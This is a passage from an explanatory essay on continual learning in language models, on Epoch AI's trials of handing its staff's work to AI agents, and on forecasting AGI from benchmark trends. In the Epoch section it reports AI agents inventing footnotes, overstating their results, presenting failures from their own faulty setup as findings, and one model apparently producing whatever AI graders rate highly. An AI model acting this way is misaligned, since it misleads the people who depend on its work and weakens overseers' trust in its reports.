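The last row shows that the network can do both tasks. Training on the new task alone doesn't find that solution because the new example doesn't penalise wrong answers on the old task. A language model can spread its abilities more widely across its billions of weights, but its tasks share weights too.

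The last row also shows the oldest remedy, called replay, which mixes old examples with the new ones. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues, 2026) found that replaying a small share of old examples is a better use of computing power than making the model larger, but replaying a large share is not. This helps a developer, who has the original training data, but the company with the sales reports doesn't have that data.

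### Low-rank adapters

Another remedy is to leave the original weights alone and train a small addition. Transformer, an AI news site, compares this in *Teaching AI to learn* to putting a sticky note with your own changes in a cookbook. The method is called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. For a grid of weights W, the model uses

W′ = W + BA

where W stays fixed and training changes only B and A, two long, thin grids. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million weights. With B eight columns wide and A eight rows high, the two hold 65,536 between them, or 0.4% as many. The operator can also take the adapter off and get the original model back exactly.

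An adapter doesn't rule out forgetting. The model runs on W′, so a bad adapter can spoil old abilities for as long as it is on, and later updates to the same adapter can overwrite earlier ones. But some large models seem to tolerate repeated updates better than researchers expected. *Simple Recipe Works* (Hu, Shim and colleagues, 2026) studies pre-trained robot models that learn one task after another through reinforcement learning, with training restricted to a small share of the weights. Researchers usually expect such plain sequential training to cause catastrophic forgetting, but the paper calls these models "natural continual learners".

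Updating an adapter while a model serves users is also becoming faster. Normally the model processes a conversation once to answer and again to learn from it. *Online Learning for LLMs* (Derehag, 2026) kept the intermediate results of the first pass and used them for training. For six answers of 64 tokens each, this added about 2 seconds of work during serving, saved 34 seconds afterwards, and produced the same updates as the usual method. It also raised peak memory on the serving machine from 3 to 16 gigabytes for a model with only 1.5 billion weights, an increase that would matter to an operator with thousands of users.

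### Test-time training

In test-time training, the model treats the text in front of it as training data. Tandon and colleagues have it read 1,000 tokens, predict each from the ones before, and then adjust its weights before it reads the next 1,000:

Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η × (average gradient of the prediction error over batch i)

W is the weights that change, and η is the learning rate. A sliding window covers the most recent 8,000 tokens, and the weights store a compressed version of everything older. To limit forgetting, the update changes only some of the layers in the last quarter of the network, and each of those is paired with a fixed layer that preserves what the model learned in pre-training.

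A model gains little from updating itself on a text unless its original training prepared it to do so. During that training, the team let the model update itself on each practice text, measured its errors along the way, and adjusted the starting weights to reduce those errors, so that the model would learn well from later updates.

The largest version had 3 billion weights. With 128,000 tokens of context, it predicted text slightly better than a model with full attention and processed it 2.7 times as fast. But it found the hidden random code only 3% of the time, compared with 64% for full attention. Compression keeps the general meaning of a text and drops details that look irrelevant, which on Monday may include the April rule. Training was also 3.4 times slower than usual on short texts, which make up most of pre-training.

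These updates don't give the assistant a memory it can use on Friday either, because the model goes back to its starting weights for each new text. The method is therefore a way to handle long context with less compute. An operator could save the changed weights instead, but would then have to deal with the model forgetting as it learns from many texts, which the experiments don't cover.

### Self-distillation

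Self-distillation comes closer to what the manager wants. It relies on the fact that a model can already do the right thing while the correction is in its context, and trains it to do the same without the correction. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use one model in two roles. The student sees only the question. The teacher sees the question and an expert's worked example. The student writes an answer, the teacher works out how likely it would have been to write each token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The quantity to reduce is

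loss = average of [log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | question, example)]

over answers the student writes. The first term comes from the student and the second from the teacher. This is a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. In practice, the team got the best results from a variant that measures the distance in the other direction.

Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to copy the expert's text, which may be very different from anything it would write itself. The teacher is the same model with a worked example in view. Its answers are closer to the model's own, so learning from them changes the model less and does less damage to old abilities. On a test of choosing software tools, the model solved 42% of the problems alone and 100% with a worked example, yet the teacher differed from the original model only about half as much as a fine-tuned model did.

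The main tests used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. In one test, the model had to learn about natural disasters from 2025 that were too recent to be in its training data. The table shows the share of answers that were correct in every detail and the share of correct answers to indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year.

| Method | Every detail right | Indirect questions |
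|---|---|---|
| No new training | 0% | 0% |
| More pre-training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Retrieval that always finds the right article | 91% | 100% |

Self-distillation clearly beats the other kinds of training, and judging by the 9%, a model may absorb very little from just reading new text. But the retrieval system did slightly better than self-distillation. For facts that someone has written down, changing the weights is no more accurate than a search that works. It helps when the search fails or there is no document to find.

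The results on skills are a better argument for self-distillation. The team trained one model on chemistry questions, then tool use, then medical questions. With self-distillation, the model kept each skill while it learned the next, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning each skill declined once training moved on. The benefit also grew with model size. On the chemistry questions, self-distillation did worse than fine-tuning at 3 billion weights, but was 4 points better at 7 billion and 7 points better at 14 billion, probably because larger models make better use of the worked example. If that trend continues, leading models should gain more than these did.

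The method takes about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, some forgetting remains, and the student sometimes starts an answer with "Based on the text" when it has no text. The method also needs good examples from experts. The manager's correction arrives in an ordinary user conversation, and Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from such conversations to future work. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, similar methods had difficulty replacing outdated facts, which would matter here too.

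### Nested Learning

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, change the design of the network itself. They point out that a Transformer has parts that work at two extreme speeds. Attention responds to every token, while the weights never change after release. The team, most of whom work at Google, add blocks that update at speeds in between. A block with interval C follows this rule:

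- After every C tokens, θ ← θ − (sum over the last C tokens of η × gradient of the error).
- At all other times, θ stays the same.

Here θ stands for the block's weights. If three blocks update every 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, then over a text of 100,000 tokens the fastest changes 100 times, the middle one 10 times and the slowest once. The fastest block adapts and forgets quickly. If it loses something useful, a slower block may still have it, and the design lets that knowledge return to the faster one. The resulting model, called Hope, combines these blocks with a component that adjusts its own learning as it processes text.

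Hope did well as a language model at small sizes. With 1.3 billion weights, it averaged 58.0% on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with 53.4% for a standard Transformer. It was weaker at exact recall. On one test of extracting details from documents, it scored 41.9%, compared with 67.3% for the Transformer.

To test continual learning, the team took existing Llama 3 models, the larger with 8 billion weights, gave their layers different update speeds, and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. The modified models beat several older methods at sorting customer queries and encyclopedia entries as new categories kept arriving. In another test, models had to learn to translate two languages they hardly knew, Manchu and Kalamang, into English. An ordinary model that learned the languages one after the other in its context lost nearly all its gains. A version of Hope with three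 extra update speeds did almost as well as the ordinary model had done when it learned each language separately.

That result comes about as close as any here to the textbook goal of continual learning, but both languages were in one continuous context. The test doesn't show whether the model would retain Manchu after a month of other work.

### Larger models and repeated updates

Results from later in 2026 include weight updates to bigger models and updates based on feedback from use. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), an open model with 27 billion weights diagnosed its own failures in conversation and edited the weights behind them without gradient descent. It then scored 6.6 points higher on 490 problems it had never seen. On one of them, the original model had repeated one sentence 549 times without answering. Some of the gain may therefore come from fixing faults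 like this, which is useful but different from learning a job.

*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) tests repeated learning more directly. Qwen3-8B was trained on logs of user feedback, answered users again, and was then trained on feedback about its new answers. It improved both times. The test used simulated users and only two rounds, but a deployed assistant would need this same cycle.

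*Are we in a continual learning overhang?* concludes from recent research that learning in the weights may be closer than most people assume. The many methods that work at small scale support that conclusion. But none of these experiments used a leading commercial model, and it is hard to know whether that is because of a technical obstacle, the cost of retesting a model after every change, or companies keeping their results private.

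### The case for a different kind of learner

Richard Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed think the field needs a different starting point. They founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience instead of from human data. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that nobody used to need the term "continual learning", because "all learning is continual". He and Javed also believe the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's picture of it will always be approximate, so the agent has to keep revising it. They call this the big world hypothesis, and it is also why they consider synthetic data "a big mistake".

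Their best-known technique, continual backpropagation, addresses a problem related to forgetting. A network that trains for a long time on changing tasks can gradually lose the ability to learn anything new, partly because many of its units stop contributing. Continual backpropagation adds a step to gradient descent that tracks how useful each unit is and occasionally resets a few of the least useful ones to random values, so the network always has some spare capacity.

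This protects future learning more than it protects old memories, because a unit that looks useless this month may hold something that will be useful next year. Even so, Sutton thinks the ideas behind the algorithm can eliminate forgetting completely. Oak Lab aims to build a mind with a trillion weights that keeps learning, stays coherent and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. If that requires a new kind of agent, the missing advance is much larger than a method for updating today's models.

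Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a narrower argument in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). Byrnes's example of real learning is an agent that starts with random weights and teaches itself the video game Breakout. A fixed rule changes its weights after each move, and over a million steps it becomes an expert. Byrnes then imagines training a Transformer to predict the agent's moves throughout that process and freezing the Transformer's weights. To keep imitating the agent as it improves, the Transformer would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes without changing its own weights. An ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could do that, but Byrnes thinks that a real Transformer can't and that the only practical way to find out what a learning algorithm will learn is to run it.

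Because pre-training is largely imitation of human text, Byrnes expects that a language model can imitate a person before or after a month of studying mathematics, but can't do the month of learning itself. Applying this to Amodei's suggestion, he argues that a country of human geniuses sealed off for a hundred years would emerge with new sciences, but doubts that frozen models with long contexts would. He adds that no context window can turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.

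Byrnes also proposes a test in which a model is trained on data with all linear algebra removed, then given linear algebra textbooks in its context and asked to solve hard problems that go beyond them. He predicts that it would fail, because each concept depends on others and the model has to make sense of the books from scratch, in a limited number of layers, every time it produces a token. It would understand its own notes no better than the books. A human student with the same books would succeed after some weeks because her brain changes as she reads.

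In the comments on the post, one reader replied that a model can get around the limit on layers by writing. It could explain a matrix to itself in simple terms, and the stored keys and values for that explanation would work much like changed weights. Reinforcement learning could teach it to write explanations that work well for it. The reader conceded that this might be messy and inefficient, but thought that AI research, at least, may not require concepts as new to the model as linear algebra would be in this example. Byrnes answered that no explanation can teach someone eigenvectors in a single pass if they have never seen a matrix.

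Neither of them had run the experiment. The success of in-context learning in the ARC games doesn't settle the question either, because those games rely on ideas such as shape and gravity that any model already has.

### Whether partial methods could add up

Byrnes's argument allows for systems that change their weights. He writes that if a program collected new data and trained a model on it in a loop, any continual learning would come from that loop and not from imitation. He adds that such a system might or might not exist. Self-distillation is a step in that direction. An assistant could keep the day's conversations in its context, write facts such as the April rule in a file, and train overnight on whatever it had learned to do that day, with some old examples mixed in. Each of these parts already exists. If they work together, what remains would mostly be integrating them, and Patel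 would be right to expect gradual improvement.

Byrnes is sceptical of some of the parts. When a reader pointed him to Doc-to-LoRA, a Sakana AI method in which a second network almost instantly produces an adapter from a document, he thought it was a cool idea but not real continual learning. For him, that means building new concepts on top of earlier new concepts without any obvious limit. Most experiments in this area are far too short to show that. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) has a useful design, in which a model learns 20 facts one at a time and is tested after each on whether it can still use the earlier ones, but the facts don't build on one another.

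A longer version of Byrnes's test would distinguish between the positions. Researchers would train a large model on data that leaves out some field of knowledge, then have two copies study that field for several months. Both copies would use long context and notes, but only one would also update its weights, every night, with known methods. Each week, researchers would give both copies harder problems that build on the previous weeks' material and check whether they had kept their old abilities. Human students would take the same course for comparison.

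If the copy with fixed weights kept pace with the students, Amodei would be right that context is enough, and no breakthrough would be needed for this ability. If only the copy with changing weights kept pace, Byrnes would be right that context is not enough, but Khoja and Hiscott's standard breakthrough would look like an overestimate, since the methods are already known. If both copies levelled off after a few weeks while the students kept improving, and larger models levelled off at the same point, that would be strong evidence for Sutton's view that the field needs a different kind of learner. Training a leading model from scratch for this would be very expensive. A cheaper substitute is to invent a branch of mathematics that no existing model has seen and that would take a person months to learn.

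## Judgement and generalisation in real work

Most tasks on the AGI scorecard are clearly defined, and a tester can quickly tell whether the model has succeeded. Office work is often less clear. Someone who writes a sales report also has to decide which figure the manager most needs to see, notice when a number looks wrong, and know when the draft is good enough to send. A model with a perfect memory could still be bad at all of this, with little effect on its AGI Score.

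### Epoch AI's attempts to automate its own work

In 2026, Epoch AI tried three times to hand its own staff's work to AI, because the usual tests were no longer informative. Models had matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic job tasks, shortly after its release. Yet *How close is AI to taking my job?* (Epoch AI, 2026) points out that the economic effects of AI remained small.

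Anson Ho, the researcher who wrote that article, gave AI agents three tasks in February. Claude Code rebuilt the web page for a complicated economic model, but many of the rebuilt version's predictions were far from the original's. ChatGPT Atlas, an agent that operates a web browser, copied an article into newsletter software and then made up the footnotes. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from survey results, and Ho gave it about forty comments over two rounds. Claude added the missing graphs and links but made new mistakes, and Ho decided he would be better off rewriting the article from scratch.

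In October, Epoch AI widened the trial to 11 tasks and six models. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, explain that each model got about as much background as a new employee, along with its own workspace and Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help. Staff graded the work by hand against the requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each.

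*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gave results for newer models in November. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models in this round met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so the 17-point gap must come largely from things that benchmarks don't measure.

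Mowshowitz (2026), in a review of GPT-6.2 Astra titled *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes the model as having very high intelligence and "very low wisdom". It solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. It also seems very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

An average of 82% can be far from success, because an employer needs a piece of work to be right in every respect that matters. If a task has 20 requirements and the model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all 20 only about 2% of the time (0.82²⁰ ≈ 0.02). With a 95% chance on each requirement, it would succeed on 36% of tasks, and with 99%, on 82% of them. Real requirements are not independent, but models often meet most of a task's requirements without meeting all of them.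 AA-Briefcase simulates office projects that last several weeks, with thousands of emails, chat messages and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met more of the benchmark's criteria than any other model then tested, but met all of them on only 3% of tasks.

No model passed any task, partly because Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task after finding that Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that work. The trial was also small, and most new employees can ask a colleague when they are stuck.

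Scores on work that people judge are also rising quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of freelance projects on which human judges rate an AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. Fable 5 later reached 15.8% with the help of a better harness, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

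### Which faults practice might cure

Hong found that models in the research tasks repeatedly reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, had trouble picking out the main findings and preferred their own output to better work by people. If learning on the job would cure these faults, they are part of the gap that Khoja and Hiscott already identified; otherwise, their list is incomplete.

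Learning should help most where the model doesn't know the workplace. Ho thought Claude's article was weaker partly because Claude knew too little about his preferences, and he expects continual learning to help with that. But information about preferences is not always enough. In the October trial, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still crammed too much into its chart, while an Epoch designer made a clean and simple one. Forty comments didn't fix Claude's article either. Feedback on a hundred charts might succeed where forty comments on one article failed, but these trials were too short to test this.

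Memory would help less with reused ideas. It could stop a model from proposing a project that Epoch finished last year, but it wouldn't supply a better one. Relying on a first attempt is a habit that a standing instruction to write three drafts might change without any learning. The model would then have to recognise the best draft, which is harder.

Models have trouble with main findings for at least two reasons. Some findings matter only to a particular audience, and a model could learn over time what Epoch's readers care about. Other mistakes have nothing to do with the audience. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models' abilities. A careful researcher would suspect the setup even on their first day in the job. With a better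 memory, Astra would probably check the output limit next time, but it would have to generalise the lesson to also suspect a mislabelled column or a broken sensor.

The most serious fault in a system meant to learn from experience is a preference for its own work, because the system has to tell good attempts from bad ones to improve. A model that rates its cluttered chart above the designer's will save the wrong lesson, and more practice could strengthen that preference. Greenblatt similarly said in 2025 that models judge their own work less reliably than people do. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), agents asked to invent a training method also overstated their results. Feedback from people could correct such errors, but the system would then learn only as fast as people could grade its work.

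### Sutskever and Karpathy on generalisation

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, thinks that models' weaknesses in practical work come from a deeper problem with generalisation, the ability to apply what one has learned to unfamiliar kinds of cases. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

Sutskever compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best competitors. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. He expects the second to have the better career, and he thinks models are like the first, because developers train them on every competition problem they can find and on more that they create. The resulting model is brilliant at competitions but can still get stuck on an ordinary bug. In his example,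 a model fixes one bug but introduces a second, then fixes the second when the user points it out but brings back the first.

He also argued that people need far less data. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. Evolution may explain part of this, since our ancestors needed to see and move long before there were cars. But it can't have prepared anyone for mathematics or programming, and people learn those from relatively little practice too. Sutskever inferred that people have a better way of learning. He estimated that a machine that learns as well as a person was five to 20 years away. A few days later he added on X that scaling up current methods would keep bringing improvements, but something important would still be missing.

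The comparison with the teenager is less one-sided than it looks, because the teenager has already spent 16 years watching objects move. A fairer comparison would measure how many examples a model that has finished training needs to learn something new.

In October 2025, Karpathy told Patel that AGI was about a decade away because models weren't intelligent enough, handled too few kinds of input, couldn't use computers properly and had no continual learning. He had just written nanochat, a small program for training a chatbot, and had found coding agents of little use because its code was unlike most code on the internet. For example, the models kept trying to replace his own routine for coordinating several chips with the standard one. This looks much like the reuse of existing ideas that Hong found a year later.

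Karpathy suspects that models remember too much. People, especially children, are bad at memorising, and he thinks this forces them to look for general patterns. He would like researchers to remove much of a model's stored knowledge and keep the part it uses to solve problems. If he is right, a system that retained everything it encountered at work might generalise less well.

His opinion of coding agents has improved since then. In January 2026 he wrote that within a few weeks he had gone from writing most of his code himself to leaving about 80% of it to agents. His remaining complaints were mostly about judgement. The agents acted on wrong assumptions without checking them, didn't ask when they were confused, and wrote needlessly complicated code.

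### Whether generalisation is a separate problem

People on AI discussion forums disagree about whether poor generalisation and the need for so much data are separate problems or consequences of the lack of continual learning.

Those who see a single problem can argue that people grasp new tasks quickly by drawing on years of earlier learning, during which they chose what to look at and corrected their mistakes. A model with fixed weights has no such history with a workplace, so it falls back on patterns from its training, as Karpathy's coding agents did. The ARC games give this argument some support. Models looked like poor reasoners there partly because the harness kept discarding what they had worked out.

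A learner can remember every case and still infer the wrong rule. Suppose an AI sales assistant prepares reports for customers, and for each of the first 40, the manager tells it when that customer's financial year starts. All the customers who pay in pounds have years starting in April, and all those who pay in euros have years starting in January. The assistant remembers every case and concludes that the currency determines the financial year. Customer 41 pays in pounds but starts its year in January, so the assistant gets the report wrong. It should have looked up the date in the customer's own accounts.

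More experience would eventually expose the mistake, but it could take a long time. If one customer in 50 breaks the currency rule, there is about a 45% chance (0.98⁴⁰) that the first 40 include no exception. The assistant would need about 150 customers to have a 95% chance of meeting one, so its poor generalisation increases the amount of data it needs.

A human colleague would probably never have adopted the currency rule, because companies choose their own financial years. The assistant has very likely read that too, and it has the 40 cases, so better storage would not help. It failed to use that fact to choose between two rules that both fitted the cases. The system in *Continual Learning Bench* that dismissed its earlier disease studies failed in a similar way, and so did Opus 4.7 when it carried a wrong rule about clicking from the first level of a game into the second.

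Part of the disagreement is over what "continual learning" means. If it means keeping new information, which the scorecard's storage tests measure, then the currency mistake is a separate problem. Byrnes also expects a continual learner to keep building new concepts on earlier ones, which no system could do for long while drawing wrong rules from its experience. His definition therefore includes good generalisation, and someone using it could still say that only one thing is missing. But that one thing would be much larger than the storage Khoja and Hiscott had in mind, and their reasons for expecting a standard breakthrough wouldn't apply to it.

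Researchers can test generalisation separately from long-term memory by giving people and models the same few dozen cases, keeping them all in view, and then asking about new ones. Nothing has to be remembered between sessions, so weak long-term memory can't explain a difference in results. ARC-AGI-3 with full record-keeping comes close to such a test, and GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. That is strong evidence against the claim that models always need more experience than people to learn something new, although Astra may have practised on similar games. In Epoch's design task, by contrast, Fable 5.1 could see the examples and still missed what made them good, though the designer had probably worked in that style for much longer.

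### What the Riemann proof can show

The most impressive evidence against Sutskever comes from mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes this proof as one of a rapid series by AI. Claude can't have memorised a proof that nobody had found. The work also called for something like judgement. The proof is written in Lean, which lets a computer check that every step is valid, but that check doesn't show which unfinished approach is worth another week.

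Still, bad judgement does less harm in mathematics than in most work. A system can try many approaches and discard the failures, because Lean catches false proofs before they do any harm. Lean also lets a developer train a model on its successes without asking a person to grade them. No similar program can confirm that a sales report emphasises the right figure. Claude also didn't have to decide what was worth proving, because mathematicians had agreed for well over a century that this problem was important. Alpöge, an expert, also describes guiding the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end.

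The first version of the proof ran to 17.4 million lines, and Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. Models in Epoch's research tasks relied on their first attempts, but here Claude greatly improved on one. A computer can count the lines and check that the shorter proof still works, so Claude had a clear measure of progress, which nobody has for fixing a cluttered chart.

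The proof also gives little evidence of how much data Claude needed. Sutskever's first student, who practised for 10,000 hours, might solve a famous problem too. To answer his objection, someone would have to show that Claude learned a new kind of work from about as much practice as a person needs.

Experimental science falls between proofs and office work, since a computer can check some parts of it. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week study in which 35 laboratories ran 936 agents that wrote papers and reviewed one another's. People chose the topics and budgets, and the rules left the coding and writing to the agents. The agents checked work reliably when they could run the code. Almost a third of the first laboratory's agents openly corrected their own claims before publishing them, so models don't always overrate their work when they can test it. But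 the agents produced few new ideas. *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (Times Higher Education, 2026), a report on the research, adds that they still needed human guidance.

Current AI graders are poor judges of ideas, which limits how well they could fill the gap. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Evans (2026) asked scientists to rate ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers, and 6,749 replied. AI graders agreed only weakly with their ratings. No model suggested without prompting that an effect might not exist, which human researchers do more freely.

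Evans also found that a model with only 14 billion weights, trained on the scientists' ratings, beat leading models at predicting those ratings by up to 27% and came close to the consistency of human reviewers. This suggests that developers can train some kinds of judgement directly through ordinary engineering, without waiting for continual learning. But the scientists favoured ideas that resembled their own, and valued an idea's chance of being true above its novelty. A model trained on their ratings might therefore learn to reuse familiar ideas, which is one of the faults Hong found at Epoch.

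## Putting dates on AGI from trend lines

Forecasters usually predict when AGI will arrive by taking a measurement that is rising, assuming it will keep rising at the same rate, and calculating when it will reach a chosen level. This calculation is simple with the AGI Score. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released 2.4 years later in August 2025, scored 57%.

(57 − 27) / 2.4 = 12.5 points a year

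At that rate, new models would gain the 38 points between 57% and 95% in about three years, which gives August 2028.

Khoja's forecast is close to this. In October 2025 he gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on the article he wrote that the latest models had made him more confident in it. Khoja and Hiscott had looked at how research was advancing on each gap rather than drawing a line through the totals. The agreement between the two methods is only weak confirmation, because the line rests on two points.

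### What two scores can support

Many different curves pass through two points, and they reach 95% at very different times.

| Curve through both scores | Reaches 95% |
|---|---|
| Same percentage growth every year | Spring 2027 |
| Straight line | August 2028 |
| S-curve that levels off at 100% | August 2030 |

The scores don't favor any one of these. Scores often follow an S-curve on tests with a maximum, because the last points tend to be the hardest. Marking also adds uncertainty, since two testers can reach different totals. If both totals were wrong by 3 points in opposite directions, the straight line would reach 95% as early as December 2027 or as late as September 2029.

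A more serious problem is that 20 of the 30 points came from gains that cannot be repeated. Ten came from adding image and sound input, a step a developer can take only once. Without those 10 points, the rate falls to 8.3 points a year and the date moves to early 2030. Another 10 came from mathematics and from reading and writing, where GPT-5 already has full marks, so its successors can gain nothing more.

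It is fairer to extend each ability separately and stop it at 10 points.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Straight line to August 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, reading and writing (20 points) | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 | 9.1 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Recall | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 3 |
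| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **72.6** |

The same two profiles now give about 73% in August 2028 instead of 95%. The total stops rising at 77% in late 2032, because the three abilities that did not improve between 2023 and 2025 account for the other 23 points. This projection is probably too pessimistic about speed and recall, where the scorecard's steps were too coarse to show real progress.

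Storage is the harder limit. While the storage score stays at zero, the total cannot pass 90%, which the original straight line reaches in spring 2028. A model with full marks everywhere else would still need 5 of the 10 storage points to reach 95%. Anyone who uses the line to predict 95% by August 2028 is therefore assuming that researchers will have made most of the missing advance by then, which is what is in dispute.

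### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Broader measures have many more data points. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score for each model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The index has no maximum, and no score on it corresponds to AGI.

Epoch AI fitted two straight lines to data from 1 September 2026. The first covers the 10 models that each set a new record among non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and rises by 6 points a year. The second covers 13 record-setting reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and rises by 14 points a year. The table compares actual scores with both lines. Values on the non-reasoning line after February 2025 are extrapolated from Epoch AI's fit.

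| Model | Released | Score | Old line | Reasoning line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 123.0 | – |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 132.6 | 137.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 138.4 | 150.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 143.7 | 162.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 | 145.2 | 165.3 |

Astra's score comes from Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). The score is above the reasoning line but within Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval, which ran from about 162 to 171 at the time. The line reaches 169 in early December, so Astra arrived about three months ahead of the trend.

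That is a small surprise, and other indexes give different results. Pixel Magazine reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 points on its own index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and 5 fewer than Claude Fable 5.1. Part of the reason is that Epoch AI had only one programming result for Astra, from a run at medium reasoning effort, and Fable 5.1 was stronger at programming.

Some people expected progress along the reasoning line to slow before now. In December 2025, Patel argued that pre-training had followed a clean trend over many orders of magnitude of computing power, while nobody had published a comparable trend for reinforcement learning, the method behind reasoning models. He cited an estimate by the researcher Toby Ord that developers would need about a million times more computing power for reinforcement learning to get a gain like the one between successive GPT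 generations. The index has stayed on its trend line since then, so a forecaster who predicted an early slowdown would have been wrong. This doesn't refute Ord, because companies also improved pre-training and their methods.

Comparing the index with the scorecard matters most for the dispute about continual learning. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the index rose by 24 points while the scorecard's storage score stayed at zero. Ordinary benchmarks don't test whether a model learns from one task to the next, so the index can keep rising without any improvement in that ability.

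### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress in units that are easier to picture. People attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, and METR uses the time they take as a measure of difficulty. Models then attempt the same tasks. METR fits a curve to the results that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. In its usual form, such a curve is

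chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that METR also reads an 80% horizon off the same curve, and that this is always much shorter. If b is 1, it is a quarter as long, so a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours would have an 80% horizon of two hours. The 80% horizon matters more to an employer who wants to hand over work without checking it.

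METR first estimated that models' time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, the doubling time was about 3.5 months for models from 2024 and 2025, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. Any AGI date projected from these trends depends heavily on which doubling time is used.

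| Doubling time | Until it reaches a working month (170 hours) | Until it reaches a working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 31 months | 56 months |
| 4 months | 18 months | 32 months |
| 3.5 months | 15 months | 28 months |

Long tasks are scarce, and METR has to keep adding them. In January 2026, it increased the number of tasks estimated to take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It published another update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America, relaying a report in *MIT Technology Review*, says the update added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

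Models' judgement lagged behind. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers have raised scores in programming and mathematics with reinforcement learning, which needs a quick and reliable check of each answer. A choice of research direction can't be checked this way, because it can take years to find out whether it was good. The fast doubling times may therefore be a poor guide to the kind of work that Hong found lacking at Epoch AI.

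METR's time horizon doesn't measure whether a model carries what it learns from one task to the next, because the tasks are separate. A model could finish a month-long task and begin the next with no memory of it, and its horizon would be just as long. A long enough horizon would still imply some learning within a task. People learn a great deal during a six-month project, and a model that finished a realistic one would need some way to do the same, whether by changing its weights or keeping good notes.

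### Whether a trend already includes breakthroughs

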